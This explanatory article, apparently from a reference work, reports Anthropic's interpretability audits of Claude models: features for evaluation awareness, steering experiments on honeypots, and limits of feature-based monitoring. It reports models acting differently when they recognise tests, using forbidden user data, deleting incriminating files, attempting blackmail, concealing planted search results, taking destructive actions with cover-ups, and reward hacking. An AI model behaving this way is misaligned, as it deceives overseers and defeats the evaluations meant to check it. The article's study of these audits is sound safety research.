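- discussions of AI safety and the Rationalist movement, a community with a long interest in the subject

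Together, the features suggested that Sonnet 4.5 increasingly represented the scenarios as artificial. For one set of honeypots, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's comments about being in a test could not explain the increase.

The researchers had to pick these features out of lists that also contained features for word fragments and for colons in data files. Ranking features by average change favours those that are active often. A feature that rises by 0.4 on every token has an average increase of 0.4, while one that rises from 0 to 4 on one token in a hundred averages only 0.04. No features for deception or secrecy stood out, but this search could easily miss a feature that matters at a single moment. Anthropic acknowledged that its experiments could not rule out deception.

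Another method supported the main finding without using activations. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

exaggerated score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If a token has a score of 2 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2 in Sonnet 4, setting α to 1 gives it a score of 2.8. When Anthropic did this for every token, the model mentioned being in a test more frequently, and often earlier in its response. The technique came from Goodfire.

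### Steering against test recognition

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress this recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It used the four features above and six more for subjects such as fantasy and living in a simulation. It also used four simple vectors of the kind it had compared with clamping in 2024, one of which contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones.

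At every token, the researchers changed the activation *a* to

a′ = a − sd,

where *d* is a direction of length one and *s* is a fixed strength. Unlike the clamping of 2024, this subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature is active. It could therefore disturb the model in ways that have nothing to do with the feature's meaning. To check for this, the team also steered with ten random features at the same strength.

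| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Highest rate with steering | Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots similar to training scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the first set of honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some led to misaligned actions. The random features had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned actions, so the steering did more than generally disrupt the model. However, the highest rate is the largest from 14 directions. The set also had only 100 prompts, so a true rate of 3% would produce no misaligned actions about one time in 20.

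In another experiment, an automated auditor held longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5. In one scenario, the model had to train a classifier and could access real user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally did not use the data. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and stated that this violated the policy. In the auditor's conversations, the model misbehaved mostly by going along with harmful instructions rather than by pursuing aims of its own.

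Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Even with steering, the model did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, so later training probably brought some improvement that did not depend on recognising tests.

Suppressing the simple vector that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation also changed the model's behaviour, making it delete incriminating files in one honeypot. The autoencoder contributed more to the search, because it drew attention to fake and fictional content without anyone specifying those concepts in advance. Similarly, dictionaries in open models seemed more useful for discovery than for controlling known concepts. But Anthropic had also noticed the model mentioning tests more often as training went on, so the autoencoder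 was not the only source of the warning.

### Features as classifiers

Researchers can use steering to see what happens when they force a change, or a classifier to see whether a feature's natural activity predicts behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic reported that classifiers built on features slightly outperformed ordinary probes, but outside researchers later attributed this result largely to a weak comparison. Anthropic asked readers of *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* to treat the work as preliminary experiments rather than a mature paper.

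In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. The researchers ran the earlier version ten times on each of 100 honeypot prompts, then sorted the 1,000 responses by the average activation of each of the four features and by the sum of the four averages.

The features were moderately good at identifying responses that mentioned a test, partly because a feature for fake content may be active on the model's own statement that a scenario is fake. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance, and they did even worse when the team measured them on the prompts alone. So although the features may influence what the model does, they would be a poor way to detect misbehaviour.

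### Claude Opus 4.5: concealment and role play

Two months later, Anthropic used a dictionary of about 3 million features to investigate an incident in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes a test in which an early version searched the web for AI news. The automated auditor had supplied fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model told the user that interpretability was making progress and did not mention the fake stories.

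A feature for prompt injections (instructions or other material planted to manipulate a model) was active on the search results. Before the response, features for ignoring prompt injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" became active. Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly identified the results as planted but represented its silence as concealment. The company often wants a model to ignore such material, but not to treat doing so as hiding something from the user.

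The researchers then searched a random sample of training transcripts for these features and found the same pattern in some. In one, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. A dictionary is well suited to this kind of search because researchers can find a feature in one strange transcript and then look for it in many others.

They also examined the fake-news incident without features. They had the model write 30 analyses of the transcript in the style of web documents, and 12 mentioned that the silence could be uncooperative or deceptive. This agrees with the feature-based interpretation, but both methods used the same model and neither proves why it stayed silent.

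Another feature, labelled as representing fraud and deception, was active when Opus 4.5 played human characters, even in an innocent exercise for training call-centre staff. The model may associate role play with deception, or may have been checking whether the role was deceptive. The label could also be too narrow. Many of the examples that activated the feature most strongly involved people assuming false identities, so it might partly represent pretending to be someone else.

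Anthropic had studied this kind of labelling problem in August 2024, reporting that a feature labelled "flower" might respond to a description of one flower but not another. To measure how often such failures occur, its researchers had Claude write pairs of sentences that differed in a single concept. They selected features that were active on only one sentence of a pair and asked Claude to use each feature's example texts to predict which sentence activated it. A wrong answer meant that the examples gave a misleading or incomplete picture of the feature.

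For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had removed the honeypot scenarios from training, hoping to make evaluation awareness less influential. It repeated the steering experiments at a strength of a quarter of the average activation's length, so an average length of 40 would mean subtracting 10 units. Anthropic found smaller effects than in Sonnet 4.5:

- In the automated audits, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, but random features had a similar though weaker effect.
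- In scenarios about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, nothing changed. Attempts at blackmail rose slightly with some directions.
- In tests of flattery and of cooperation in deceiving users, some directions made the model behave worse and others made it behave better.
- On questions about laboratory biology, scores did not change significantly, which gave no sign that the model was hiding its abilities.

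Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness affected Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is not exact, because the directions and some of the tests had changed. At the end of training, Opus 4.5 also mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Methods in the 2026 models

During 2026, sparse autoencoders became one of several tools for testing Claude models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (a later technique built on similar features) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). It described all three as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

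In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Counting only the cases where the model says it is being tested therefore underestimates evaluation awareness, which is a reason to examine activations.

Anthropic examined the internal activity behind Claude Mythos Preview's destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing, including features for "transgressive action". *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, places the autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model and lists features for strategic manipulation, bypassing security, and guilt. The researchers used gradients to find the features that most influenced an action, much as the 2024 team had done with the question about Kobe Bryant. According to *Section 4b*, another part of the summary, an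 automated system also sampled training transcripts and checked features for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, evaluation awareness, and distress.

Later system cards reported similar patterns. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that it internally represented these actions as transgressive as it took them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

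The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema describes how Anthropic tested them. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects this awareness to a specific choice the model made.

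| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These scores reflect a set of tools, so they don't measure sparse autoencoders alone. They also depend on an AI investigator interpreting the evidence correctly. The agent in *AuditBench* often failed to do this, though the newer investigator may be better at it.

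The main objection from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A judge can see that the model represented a scenario as a test and then refused a harmful request, but cannot tell whether it would have refused anyway. Finding out requires an experiment, such as running the same scenario with the representation suppressed. Anthropic's 2025 steering experiments were imperfect but did address this question.

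### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can repeat parts of Anthropic's method on Llama models that Anthropic has released and whose hidden behaviour they know. Success would show that an auditing method can work, but not that Anthropic's conclusions about Claude are correct.

The 2025 system cards for Claude models name the features that Anthropic considered important and show some of the texts that activate them. Readers can judge whether a label fits those examples. But Anthropic has not released Claude's weights or dictionaries, so nobody outside the company can test a feature on new text, look for features that the researchers overlooked or repeat the steering. Outsiders have to trust the reported activations and Anthropic's choice of which findings to publish.

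Outside researchers can test behaviour independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined an early version of Opus 4.5 before release with tests built on Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Without written reasoning, the model mentioned a test in 12.7% of responses, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. This supported Anthropic's account of the early version, but Anthropic reported that mentions rose again later in training. The institute also found that Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying tests when asked directly, so fewer mentions did not mean it was less able to recognise a test.

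*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also raises the problem that most evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate. If Claude labels a feature, investigates a transcript and judges the result, its errors may be correlated. Outsiders could use a different company's model to judge published transcripts, but they would still need Anthropic's cooperation to check the features.
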